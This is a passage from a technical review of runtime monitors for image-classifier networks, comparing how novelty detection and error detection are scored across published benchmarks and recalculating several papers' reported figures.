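*Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) compares several detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and four collections of novel images. Every detector separated novel images from correctly classified familiar images much better than from misclassified ones. Misclassified images thus often get scores like those of novel images, so a novelty detector catches some errors by accident. When the detector is tested on novelty, these catches count as false alarms because the images are familiar.

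The size of the loss is clearest in tests without novel inputs. *DOCTOR* (2021), which introduced a method for detecting misclassifications, reports the share of correct predictions a monitor must reject to catch 95% of the errors. On CIFAR-10, this share was 18.2% with the softmax confidence and 34.7% with energy. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it was 40.5% with the softmax confidence and 65.4% with energy. A third score, based on the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much the data vary in each direction, did about as badly as energy on CIFAR-100, at 66.7%. These networks are old, but the test isolates errors on familiar inputs, which novelty benchmarks leave out.

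Franc and colleagues constructed an artificial problem in which the conflict is as strong as it can be. Three familiar classes are bell curves along a line, and the novel inputs form a narrow peak at the centre of the third class, where the label is fairly certain. They could calculate the odds of novelty and the label uncertainty exactly, so poor estimation cannot explain the conflict. Scoring by the odds of novelty gave the best AUROC for novelty, 0.88, but its error rate on accepted familiar inputs, 15.7%, was the highest among the scores that met the requirement quoted above. Scoring by label uncertainty was best for detecting errors but worst for detecting novelty, with an AUROC of 0.76, and could not meet the requirement. Combining the two scores reduced the error rate to 13.3% and kept the AUROC for novelty at 0.88.

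Their results on real images are less one-sided. With handwritten digits as familiar data and letters from the notMNIST collection as novel inputs, the best single novelty score was ViM, which combines hidden activations with class scores. Its AUROC was 0.983, against 0.936 for the softmax confidence. But when each monitor accepted 80% of the digits, ViM let through fourteen times as many errors as the softmax confidence, 0.193% against 0.014%. (On a test set of about 10,000 digits, the difference is about a dozen images.) With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and CIFAR-100 as novel, a score based on the distance to the nearest training activations did better than the softmax confidence at both tasks. Its AUROC for novelty was 0.896 against 0.871, and its error rate on accepted images was slightly lower, 0.665% against 0.676%. This score is closely related to the box monitor, so an activation-based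 score may still be useful for detecting errors, but its usefulness has to be measured in each case.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) compares the optimal rules for detecting errors and novelty, and concludes that novelty methods often harm error detection because the two rules reject different regions. Chow's rule rejects inputs near the boundary between two classes, whereas a novelty rule rejects inputs far from the training data. The training data may be dense where two classes overlap, so a novelty detector is especially likely to accept inputs there that Chow's rule would reject. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) still describes novelty methods as generally suboptimal for detecting errors, but notes that researchers often use them as baselines.

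*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises novelty researchers for scoring their methods against an "outlier" label that does not depend on the classifier, when their stated aim is to catch the classifier's incorrect predictions. Like Dario and colleagues, it recommends scoring methods against the classifier's actual errors, and it adds that a test should include several causes of error.

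### When label uncertainty stands in for novelty

Using an error score to detect novelty also fails. Li and colleagues argue that a score computed from the class outputs measures uncertainty about which known label to assign, not uncertainty about whether any known label applies.

Some familiar images have high label uncertainty because they show objects from more than one class. Many ImageNet photographs are like this, and networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the familiar images, scores based on uncertainty separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of about 0.6. Conversely, many novel images get confident labels. Across 14 networks, thresholds that passed 95% of familiar images also passed more than 60% of novel ones on average. On pictures of striped textures, the scores were no better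 than chance.

This criticism is serious for novelty detection, but only its second half matters for error detection. It is reasonable to reject an ambiguous photograph with two plausible labels, and Xia and Bouganis point out that a monitor does not need to distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones when it rejects them. However, a novel image that the network mislabels with high confidence is a missed error under either aim.

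Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of novel images. It improved novelty detection on most benchmarks with new classes. But it also reduced accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%, so the monitor had more errors to catch.

### Estimating the odds of novelty

The combined rule requires $r(x)$, which depends on novel inputs that the engineer has not seen. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that no method using only familiar data, however much of it there is, can guarantee a near-optimal monitor for every possible distribution of novel inputs. For example, vehicles may encounter dogs in one city and horses in another. The best monitor differs between the two cities, but the training data of cars, trucks and pedestrians is the same, so it cannot determine which monitor to use. A monitor built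 from familiar data can still work to the extent that its built-in assumption about novel inputs holds.

One remedy is to record unlabelled inputs during operation, some of which will be novel, and train a second classifier to distinguish the recordings from the training data. Its output can be used to estimate the ratio. Franc and colleagues and Narasimhan and colleagues both propose versions of this method. When Narasimhan and colleagues tested theirs with CIFAR-100 as familiar data, it worked well if the recordings contained the same kind of novel images as the test. On texture images, the average loss on accepted predictions was 0.218, compared with 0.402 for softmax confidence. When the novel images in the recordings came from a different source, a combination of scores that used no recordings often did better.

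The combined rule is optimal only when it uses the true odds that an input is novel, so a poor estimate of novelty can be worse than none. Narasimhan and colleagues also combined the softmax confidence with two simple quantities from the last hidden layer, using only familiar data: the sum of the absolute activations, and the residual, which is the part of the activations outside the main directions in which familiar activations vary. With ImageNet as familiar data and eight collections of novel images, adding the residual lowered the loss on five collections and raised it on three. Adding the sum of activations raised the loss on all eight.

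This also explains a disagreement about how to combine the scores. Xia and Bouganis multiply them. Their method, SIRC, calculates

$$\bigl(1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\bigr)\,\bigl(1 + e^{-b(S - a)}\bigr)$$

and rejects when the result is too high. $S$ is a quantity from the hidden layer that is lower for novel inputs. They choose $a$ and $b$ so that the second factor is about 1.05 for a typical familiar input and 21 for an input six standard deviations below the familiar average. The ranking among familiar inputs therefore stays almost as the softmax confidence had it. The disadvantage is that a very confident prediction remains acceptable even when the input is clearly novel. If the dog from the table is six standard deviations below average, it scores 0.02 × 21 = 0.42, and the ambiguous but familiar cyclist scores 0.45 × 1.05 = 0.47.

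Franc and colleagues are right that adding the terms is optimal, and multiplying them is not, when the true odds are used. The true odds are close to zero for nearly all familiar inputs, so adding them barely affects how those inputs rank. But a hidden-layer quantity varies from one familiar input to the next, and adding it blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect predictions. Xia and Bouganis observed this loss when they tried a sum on their ImageNet data. Multiplication is safer for an engineer who trusts the confidence more than the novelty estimate.

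### Joint detection in 2026

Recent work tends to keep the two scores separate and give each its own threshold. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) does this for recordings of brain activity that a network classifies as normal or abnormal. The system applies a novelty detector and an uncertainty estimate to each recording, and either can cause it to abstain or refer the case to a human expert. The network's accuracy fell almost to chance on out-of-distribution recordings, so novelty was a good reason to reject them, which it was not for the moderately brightened photographs. The novelty detector, a generative model of the data, distinguished these recordings from in-distribution data, while the softmax confidence hardly did.

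In the broadest comparison, *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested more than a dozen novelty scores, each with and without softmax confidence. When the two are paired, the monitor accepts an input only if it passes both thresholds. The monitor should accept only correct predictions on familiar inputs. They measured this with the F1 score, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are correct against the share of familiar inputs that the monitor correctly accepts. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, they tested "near" novel images, which are photographs of similar kinds of things, and "far" ones, such as digits and textures.

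| Monitor | F1, near novelty | F1, far novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence alone | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| Gram score alone | 53.2 | 46.1 |
| Softmax confidence with Gram score | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| Softmax confidence with nearest-neighbour distance | 67.7 | 58.3 |
| Softmax confidence alone, improved training | 70.7 | 61.4 |

The Gram score, which compares correlations among hidden activations with those in training, was the worst score when used alone, but it gave the largest gain on far novelty when combined with the softmax confidence. An engineer who tested each score only on its own would have discarded it. For near novelty, no second score added more than 0.3 points. The last row is for a network trained with stronger image alterations and smoother optimisation, which raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. This training helped more than adding any second score to the original network.

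The F1 gains in the table need some caution because Li, Sha and colleagues report each monitor's best result over all possible thresholds on the test data. If a monitor has two thresholds, one can always be set to have no effect, so the monitor's best result cannot be lower than that of the softmax confidence alone. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which they chose the thresholds beforehand, with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, and then tested the monitor on handwritten digits. The softmax confidence alone had an F1 of 24.4, a novelty score called ReAct had 24.9, and the two together had 26.0, about one point more than ReAct alone. With thresholds chosen on the digits themselves, the pair would have reached 31.9, so knowing the novel inputs in advance would have added almost six points.

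## What the monitors' own developers measured

Guérin and colleagues point out that, in practice, novelty detectors and error detectors differ in how researchers evaluate them. Readers therefore can't interpret a published score without knowing which inputs the developers tested and which flags they counted as correct.

### The on/off monitor on handwritten digits

Cheng and colleagues tested their on/off monitor only on classes the networks had been trained on, although their introductory example, a scooter that a network labels as a car, suggests a monitor for novel classes. They trained one network on the ten digits of MNIST and another on the 43 classes of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). They then ran each network on held-out images of the same classes, so every wrong prediction in these tests was an in-distribution error.

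For each tolerance $\gamma$, the monitor's developers report the share of images that the monitor flagged and the share of those flags that fell on misclassified images (the flag precision). They don't report the error recall or the accepted-error rate, but both can be calculated for MNIST. The network's accuracy on the 10,000 held-out images was 98.81%, so it made 119 errors. The first two rows of this table are published figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

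| | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images flagged | 7.66% | 2.01% | 0.6% | – |
| Flag precision | 10.70% | 21.89% | 31.66% | – |
| Number of flags | 766 | 201 | 60 | 0 |
| Flags on errors | 82 | 44 | 19 | 0 |
| Error recall | 69% | 37% | 16% | 0% |
| Accepted-error rate | 0.40% | 0.77% | 1.01% | 1.19% |
| Availability cost | 6.84% | 1.57% | 0.41% | 0% |

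As $\gamma$ grows, the precision of the monitor's flags rises, but some justified flags are lost. At $\gamma = 2$ the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors, and the predictions it accepts are hardly more reliable than those of the network without a monitor.

Cheng and colleagues claim in their abstract that such monitors can report "a significant portion" of misclassifications with a small false-positive rate. The claim is fair for $\gamma = 0$, where the monitor catches more than two thirds of the errors and flags 6.9% of the correct predictions. But it is hard to defend for $\gamma = 2$, the MNIST setting they single out for discussion. They emphasise that this monitor would be "largely silent" in operation and that almost a third of its flags would be justified. Their method for choosing $\gamma$ also considers only precision, so it ignores the errors that the monitor stops catching as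 the region grows.

The costs from Chow's rule provide a way to choose among the three settings. The total loss on the 10,000 images is the number of accepted errors plus $c$ times the number of flags:

| Setting | Total loss | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | $37 + 766c$ | $c$ is below 0.067 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | $75 + 201c$ | $c$ is between 0.067 and 0.177 |
| $\gamma = 2$ | $100 + 60c$ | $c$ is between 0.177 and 0.317 |
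| No monitor | $119$ | $c$ is above 0.317 |

The setting with the best published precision is therefore right only if an engineer considers an accepted error roughly three to five times as bad as a rejection. If an accepted error is a hundred times as bad, the losses are about 45 for $\gamma = 0$ and 101 for $\gamma = 2$.

### Eleven flags on traffic signs

The highest precision that Cheng and colleagues report is for traffic signs, where 54.54% of the flags at $\gamma = 3$ fell on errors. They built this monitor for a single class, the stop sign, and it watches only a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. Again they give percentages without counts. The smallest counts that reproduce all eight percentages come from a set of 240 images:

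| | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | 79 | 36 | 17 | 11 |
| Flags on errors | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| False alarms | 71 | 29 | 10 | 5 |

The 54.54% precision is probably 6 correct flags out of 11, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 83%. Multiples of these counts would fit the percentages equally well. With 480 images, for example, the precision would be 12 out of 22, and the interval would still be wide, from about 32% to 76%.

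If these counts are right, enlarging the region worked much better here than on MNIST. It removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and lost only two of the eight justified flags. This is encouraging, but eight errors are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The recall cannot be calculated, because Cheng and colleagues don't say how many errors the monitor accepted. The network's overall error rate of 3.27% can't be used to estimate that number, because it covers all 43 classes. At that rate, the network would make 7.8 errors on the 240 images, but the monitor flagged eight at $\gamma = 0$, so the error rate on these images must have been at least slightly higher than the overall rate and may have been far higher. The recall at $\gamma = 3$ is 75% if the network made eight errors on these images and 38% if it made sixteen.

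Cheng and colleagues also tried the monitor on a highway-driving system, in which a network selects the car directly ahead from the vehicles a camera detects. They give no figures for this test.

Five years later, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan present the 2018 monitor's design as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs. Their definition records the pattern of every training input, including the misclassified ones, which suits a novelty monitor. But the published test of the 2018 monitor measured errors, so Guérin and colleagues classify it as an error detector. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan also acknowledge that most of the methods they survey do not specifically address familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

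### Leaving classes out of the training data

Henzinger and colleagues tested novel inputs by leaving classes out of training. For a dataset with $n$ classes, they trained a network on the first $k$, for values of $k$ from 2 to $n-1$, then ran the network and its box monitor on test images of all $n$ classes. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

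The developers' scoring rule counts every flag on a wrong prediction as a success. If the network mistakes a 3 from a familiar class for a 2, the image counts as a detected novelty if the monitor flags it and as a miss if the monitor accepts it.

How much this matters depends on the network's accuracy and on the number of classes left out. Henzinger and colleagues give only a range of accuracies for each dataset, so the following estimates assume that accuracy is highest with few known classes and lowest with many.

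| Test | Novel images | Errors on known classes | Novel share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 of 10 classes known, 99% accuracy | about 5,000 | about 50 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 10 known, 95% accuracy | 8,000 | 100 | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 9 of 10 known, 91% accuracy | 1,000 | 810 | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 of 10 known, 71% accuracy | 1,000 | 2,610 | 28% |

On MNIST, the distinction between novelty detection and misclassification detection hardly matters, because almost every error is a novel digit. On CIFAR-10, as the number of known classes $k$ increases from two to nine, the score shifts from measuring novelty detection to mostly measuring misclassification detection. The published bar charts do not separate the two.

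One result from Henzinger and colleagues shows that the totals in their charts include errors on known classes. On traffic signs, the total number of misclassified images was higher with 19 known classes than with 18. If the total counted only novel images, it could only have fallen, since one more class had become known. The researchers attribute the rise to the 19-class network's lower accuracy, which they confirmed on the test data.

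According to a footnote, recording misclassified training inputs is not crucial for novelty detection, but leaving them out reduced the monitor's misses. The counting rule may also explain this remark. The misses include misclassified familiar inputs that the monitor accepted, so at least part of the improvement may have been in error detection.

They compared the box monitor with the on/off monitor only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the last hidden layer has 40 neurons. The on/off monitor ran out of memory on the other network's 84-neuron layer. They also compared the box monitor with softmax confidence at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, and tried combining them, with the softmax threshold deciding whenever the box monitor accepted. They found no combination that was better, and suggest that this may be because a softmax threshold is a special case of a box, drawn around the network's outputs.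 I don't find this convincing, because boxes at different hidden layers are also special cases of the same framework, and combining those did improve detection on MNIST when the network knew few classes.

### Why simulated convergence removes every false alarm

In the second version of each test, which imitated convergence, Henzinger and colleagues also recorded the test images from the known classes. They then tested on those same images, and the false alarms disappeared.

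The false alarms would have disappeared with any network and any dataset. A false alarm in these tests is a correct prediction that the monitor flags. Only images of known classes can be predicted correctly, and the monitor had already recorded every such image, so by Henzinger and colleagues' first proposition, no false alarm was possible. They describe the outcome as expected. It provides no evidence about how often the monitor would flag correct predictions on new images.

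The second version is still informative about detection. Recording more images enlarges the boxes, which could have made them cover wrong predictions that the monitor used to flag. But in many of the tests, the number of justified flags barely changed. In those tests, the boxes could expand to cover thousands more familiar images without accepting many more errors, which supports the box design.

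The developers could have estimated the false-alarm rate as well by recording half of the test images and testing on the other half. They did not split the images this way, so the relevant results are those from the first version, in which the monitor had recorded only training images and did raise false alarms.

Their advice on enlarging boxes has a similar problem. With five known digits, enlarging every box by a factor of 0.09 was enough to avoid all false alarms on MNIST. They determined this value from the test images, so it is the smallest enlargement that works for those images, and new images may need more. For traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they judged that the region had not converged sufficiently, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10% before testing.

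### Boxes for wrong predictions

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, noticed that the true positives of Henzinger and colleagues include misclassified images of known classes. For each class, their own monitor stores boxes around the activations of correctly classified training images and separate boxes around those of images that the network wrongly assigned to that class. It accepts an input if its activations lie only in a box of correct predictions, outputs "uncertainty" if they lie in both kinds of box, and rejects the input otherwise.

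Wu and colleagues score the monitor separately for each predicted class. When the network labels an image "3", a rejection counts as correct if the image shows another digit or no digit at all. They tested on 10,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, using a network with 99.24% accuracy on the digits. The network therefore misreads about 76 digits and necessarily mislabels all 10,000 pictures of clothing. A monitor that accepted every misread digit would lose less than one percentage point of overall recall, so in practice the test measures novelty detection, even though the scoring rule covers all wrong predictions.

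It also measures only one kind of novelty. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan used the same two datasets in their tutorial, with Fashion-MNIST as the only novel data, and they cite this choice as an example of unprincipled data collection. Even so, the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST were not always easy to detect. Wu and colleagues found that monitors on the output layer raised very few false alarms but accepted very many inputs they should have rejected. Splitting the training activations into smaller clusters reduced these misses considerably.

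The boxes for wrong predictions are built from few images. The network's training accuracy was 99.76%, so it misclassified about 144 of the 60,000 training images, or roughly 14 per class. With small enough clusters, the "uncertainty" answers mostly disappeared. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network separates correct from incorrect predictions well, but they warn that it may also be because some clusters contain a single image. This is a serious possibility when each class has only about 14 misclassified images to cluster.

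They also report that choosing the cluster size separately for each class can always achieve a higher F1 score than using one size for all classes. Part of that advantage is automatic, because the per-class combinations include every common setting, so the best combination on a given test set cannot score lower than the best common setting.

### Flags that a person checks

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, replaced the yes-or-no box test with a distance. For a cluster with centre $c$ whose box has half-width $r_i$ in direction $i$, the distance of the activations $p$ is

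$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{|p_i - c_i|}{r_i}.$$

The monitor computes the distance to the nearest cluster of the predicted class and flags the input if that distance exceeds a threshold, initially 1. A person then supplies the correct label for each flagged input. When too many flags turn out to be false alarms, the system raises the threshold. Once it has collected enough examples of a new class, it retrains a copy of the network to recognise that class.

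Lukina and colleagues describe the aim as high precision in detecting novel classes. But they count a flag as correct whenever the label given by a person differs from the network's prediction, so flags on misclassified inputs from known classes also count. The network was initially trained on about half of the classes. On MNIST, the flag precision was 0.81 for the distance monitor, 0.71 for a softmax threshold of 0.9, 0.60 for the original box monitor and 0.48 for random flags. The distance monitor also had the highest precision on three of the other four datasets. The exception was traffic signs, where the softmax threshold reached 0.75, the box monitor 0.70 and the distance monitor 0.67.

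These precisions are much higher than the 10.70% to 31.66% that Cheng and colleagues report for MNIST, but the monitors are not necessarily better, because precision depends strongly on how many predictions are wrong. Random flags have a precision equal to the share of predictions that are wrong, so the 0.48 indicates that nearly half of the predictions in that run were wrong. If exactly half were wrong, a precision of 0.81 means that the monitor was about four times as likely to flag a wrong prediction as a correct one. At the 1.19% error rate of the earlier test, that ratio would give a precision of about 5%. The on/off monitor at $\gamma = 0$ had a precision of 10.70% in the earlier test and was ten times as likely to flag a wrong prediction as a correct one. This comparison does not show which monitor is better, because the two tests used different networks and different kinds of error.

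Lukina and colleagues do not report recall, although they could have calculated it because every image in their experiments had a label. During operation nobody could calculate it, because the person labels only the flagged inputs and never sees the errors that the monitor accepted. They acknowledge that a monitor that flags few inputs may miss novel ones, but say that in their experience it is better for the flags to be genuine. That preference makes sense when each flag takes a person's time, and they did limit the number of labels that the person could supply. The missing recall figure matters more in a car, where nobody checks the predictions that the monitor accepts.

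*Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) extends this work with a procedure that retrains the network to improve the monitor's detection without reducing classification accuracy. Its stated problem is again the appearance of novel classes.

### From novelty to errors and back

The names of the targets also changed in a series of monitors based on the Gaussian distribution. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues introduced the first in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*. For each neuron, their monitor calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the recorded activations and sets the range from $\mu - \kappa\sigma$ to $\mu + \kappa\sigma$. It raises a flag when more than a chosen number of neurons leave their ranges. A single extreme training image therefore affects the range much less than it would a box. The disadvantage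 is that the monitor can flag an input it was built from, so the first proposition about box monitors does not hold for it.

Hashemi and colleagues name out-of-distribution detection as the task and report better performance than monitors based on intervals. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same task for networks that locate objects in a picture. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the Gaussian ranges with boxes, but it starts from a different problem, that networks make wrong predictions with high confidence. Its keywords include "Out-of-Model-Scope Detection", the term for detecting a network's errors. A good score for novelty detection in the first paper therefore does not establish how well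 the combined monitor detects errors.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) treats detecting adversarial inputs and detecting misclassifications as separate tasks. Its monitor compares a heatmap for each new input with summary heatmaps for the network's output labels. The first task uses adversarial inputs, which are images altered to mislead the network, and scores altered and clean images separately. The second uses unaltered images that the network misclassifies. The method is the same for both, but success at recognising altered images does not necessarily mean the monitor can recognise the network's mistakes.

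Yahiaoui and colleagues tested their 2026 successor to the box monitor only on novelty detection. They define the task as deciding whether an input comes from the training distribution, and the score does not depend on whether the network's prediction is correct. They compare their monitor with others on OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for novelty detection. They allow the builder to leave out training images that the network misclassified or classified with low confidence, but only because such images might make novelty detection worse.

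On a novelty benchmark, flagging a misclassified familiar image therefore counts as a false alarm, although it counts as a success under the rules of Cheng, Henzinger, Wu and Lukina and their colleagues. If a network is 94% accurate on familiar images, a monitor that flagged all of the network's errors on those images and none of its correct predictions would have a false-alarm rate of 6% on a novelty benchmark.

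## Benchmarks that score novelty and error separately

A benchmark can avoid this conflict by judging each flag twice, once as a sign that the input is unfamiliar and once as a sign that the prediction is wrong. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) did so in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. In their set-up, a flag cancels the network's prediction and an acceptance lets it through, which gives eight possible outcomes:

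| Input | Monitor | Prediction | Scored for novelty | Scored for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | flags | correct | false alarm | false alarm |
| Familiar | flags | wrong | false alarm | hit |
| Familiar | accepts | correct | right to accept | right to accept |
| Familiar | accepts | wrong | right to accept | miss |
| Unfamiliar | flags | correct | hit | false alarm |
| Unfamiliar | flags | wrong | hit | hit |
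| Unfamiliar | accepts | correct | miss | right to accept |
| Unfamiliar | accepts | wrong | miss | miss |

The two verdicts differ in four of the eight rows. For example, a flag on the mislabelled clear-day cyclist counts as a hit only when the benchmark scores error detection, and a flag on the correctly labelled car in fog counts as a hit only when it scores novelty detection.

For new classes, Ferreira and colleagues always count a flag as a hit and an acceptance as a miss, whatever the stored label. This rule normally makes no difference, because every prediction on a new class is wrong. But one of their tests used German traffic signs as the familiar data and Belgian signs as the new classes. The two countries share many signs, including the octagonal stop sign, so the network may have labelled some of the "new" images correctly. The rule would then count flags on those correct predictions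 as hits.

### What "no better than random" refers to

Ferreira and colleagues compared three monitors on a small image network with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer. The first tries to reconstruct the input image and flags it if the reconstruction is poor. The second is a version of Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor that reduces the 128 activations to two dimensions before drawing the boxes, which discards much of the information. The third, ODIN, rescales the softmax confidence and flags images for which the result is low.

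One benchmark has 79 test sets built from German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, each mixing familiar images with one of five kinds of threat: new classes, distributional shifts such as snow, sensor noise, severe sensor failures that leave an image meaningless, and adversarial attacks. According to the abstract, the monitors tested were "no more accurate than a random monitor".

This conclusion rests on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), with unfamiliar inputs as the targets. If $TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of targets that the monitor flags and accepts, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the same numbers for non-targets, then

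$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

A perfect monitor has an MCC of 1. A monitor that flags familiar and unfamiliar inputs at the same rate has an MCC of 0, however high that rate is. These are some of the published values:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Reconstruction | Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
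| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| German signs | heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs | heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"No better than random" fits most of these values, but the box monitor did slightly better than chance on all three tests with new classes. It flagged 84% to 91% of the new images, but also 61% to 79% of the familiar ones, which would be too many false alarms to be useful in a car. Ferreira and colleagues ran a statistical test on the MCC values and found no difference between the three monitors, but the test did not include a random monitor.

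Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile. A novelty monitor's false-alarm rate depends only on the familiar images, so it should hardly change when the threat changes. But on CIFAR-10, the reconstruction monitor's false-alarm rate was 0% in the test with rotated images, 42% with heavy snow and 89% with attacked images. The researchers tried several settings for each monitor, which may explain part of the variation. For the rotated images, they report no false alarms, a recall of 71% and an MCC of 0, which is impossible if the test included any familiar images. ODIN's threshold was the lowest confidence it gave to any training image, so it should have flagged hardly any familiar images, but it flagged at least 99% of the German signs in the new-class tests. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the three methods, although its scoring scheme is sound.

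For the error target, the published table covers only familiar images and gives the MCC of the network and its monitor together. On traffic signs, the network alone had an MCC of 0.96, which fell to 0.64 with the box monitor and to about 0.5 with either of the other two monitors. On CIFAR-10, the box monitor reduced the MCC from 0.74 to 0.61. On familiar images, a monitor can help only by catching the network's errors, and the false alarms outweighed that benefit.

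In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues write that this benchmark shows many false positives and false negatives in detecting model failures. That claim goes further than the 2021 tables, which report false-alarm and miss rates for novelty detection.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested both targets more systematically. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones: three collections of new classes, three shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks. They used two networks for each familiar dataset, which gave 54 scenarios.

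A simulated perfect novelty detector had a median error recall below 0.93 on the new classes, and its recall was even lower under shift and attack.

The recall on new classes follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a test has equal numbers of familiar and novel-class images, and the network mislabels a share $e$ of the familiar ones. The perfect novelty detector catches all the errors on novel images and none on familiar ones, so

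$$\text{error recall} = \frac{1}{1+e}.$$

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) uses networks from the same source and reports error rates of 7% to 8% on CIFAR-10 and 27% on CIFAR-100. The formula gives a recall of about 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.79 for CIFAR-100. Doubling the number of novel images would raise the CIFAR-10 recall to about 0.96 with the same network and monitor. The monitor would still miss real errors, but their share of the total depends on how many novel images the tester includes.

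The brightness test from the first section illustrates both losses for shifted images. At factor 3, the network was right on 55.2% of the images, compared with 93.7% of the originals. If a test set combines 10,000 originals with their 10,000 brightened copies, a perfect novelty detector flags all the copies, of which 4,480 are mislabelled. Its precision at detecting errors is 45%, so more than half of its flags cancel correct predictions. It also misses the 630 errors on the originals, so its recall is 88%.

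Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: the box monitor, the Mahalanobis distance, softmax confidence, energy, and the last two combined with ReAct, which clips unusually high activations. For each pair of monitors, they tested whether one consistently outscored the other across the 54 scenarios. The rankings for detecting errors differed from those for detecting novelty. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for novelty, and ReAct's advantage was clearer for errors.

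The box monitor had the highest error recall, but it had only its fixed boundary, while each of the other five monitors used the threshold with the best F1 score. Its high recall may therefore result from a tight boundary rather than an especially good separation of errors from correct predictions.

Across the same 54 scenarios, leaving misclassified training images out when building a box monitor raised its mean error recall from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision was 0.68 in both cases.

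Both changes were statistically significant, although the loss of precision was too small to appear in the rounded figures. The significance of the gain in recall means little, because recall could not have fallen in any scenario. Guérin and colleagues used a single box per class for this test, and leaving out images can only shrink a box and add flags. The experiment does establish that recall rose by about two percentage points with almost no loss of precision.

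### Testing new classes without a change of style

If a test's novel images come from a different source than the familiar ones, a monitor may react to differences in style or image processing instead of to the new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to prevent this in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking 31,807 photographs of 637 new classes from the same larger collection as ImageNet's 1,000 familiar classes. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the familiar ones. They then scored nine detectors on 13 networks, both on detecting new classes and on detecting the networks' errors.

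The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of five detectors. "Max-Logit" is the largest unnormalised class score. The detectors in the last three rows use activations from the last hidden layer.

| Detector | Photographs: new classes | Photographs: errors | Sketches: new classes | Sketches: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.8 | 86.9 | 46.4 | 76.8 |
| Max-Logit | 80.5 | 84.1 | 41.0 | 72.6 |
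| ViM | 79.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 | 64.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 51.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 59.3 | 55.0 | 26.3 | 47.2 |

The known-class images in the first two columns are ordinary photographs. No detector, including the four not listed here, beat softmax confidence by more than one point at detecting new classes, and none matched it at detecting errors.

In the last two columns, sketches of known classes replace those photographs. All the detectors then tended to give the sketches higher novelty scores than photographs of new classes. The nearest-neighbour distance did so in about three out of four pairs, a poor result for a monitor that should find new classes. It was also slightly worse than chance at finding errors. Franc and colleagues had found a nearest-neighbour score slightly better than softmax confidence at both tasks on CIFAR-10, so the performance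 of such scores varies greatly between networks and datasets.

Yang and colleagues investigated why Max-Logit is better than softmax confidence at detecting new classes but not at detecting errors. The two ranked the novel images almost identically. Max-Logit was slightly worse at ranking correctly labelled familiar images high, but it ranked more of the mislabelled ones high, as if they were trustworthy. This improves its score on a novelty test because the mislabelled images are familiar. Xia and Bouganis observed the same behaviour in the energy score.

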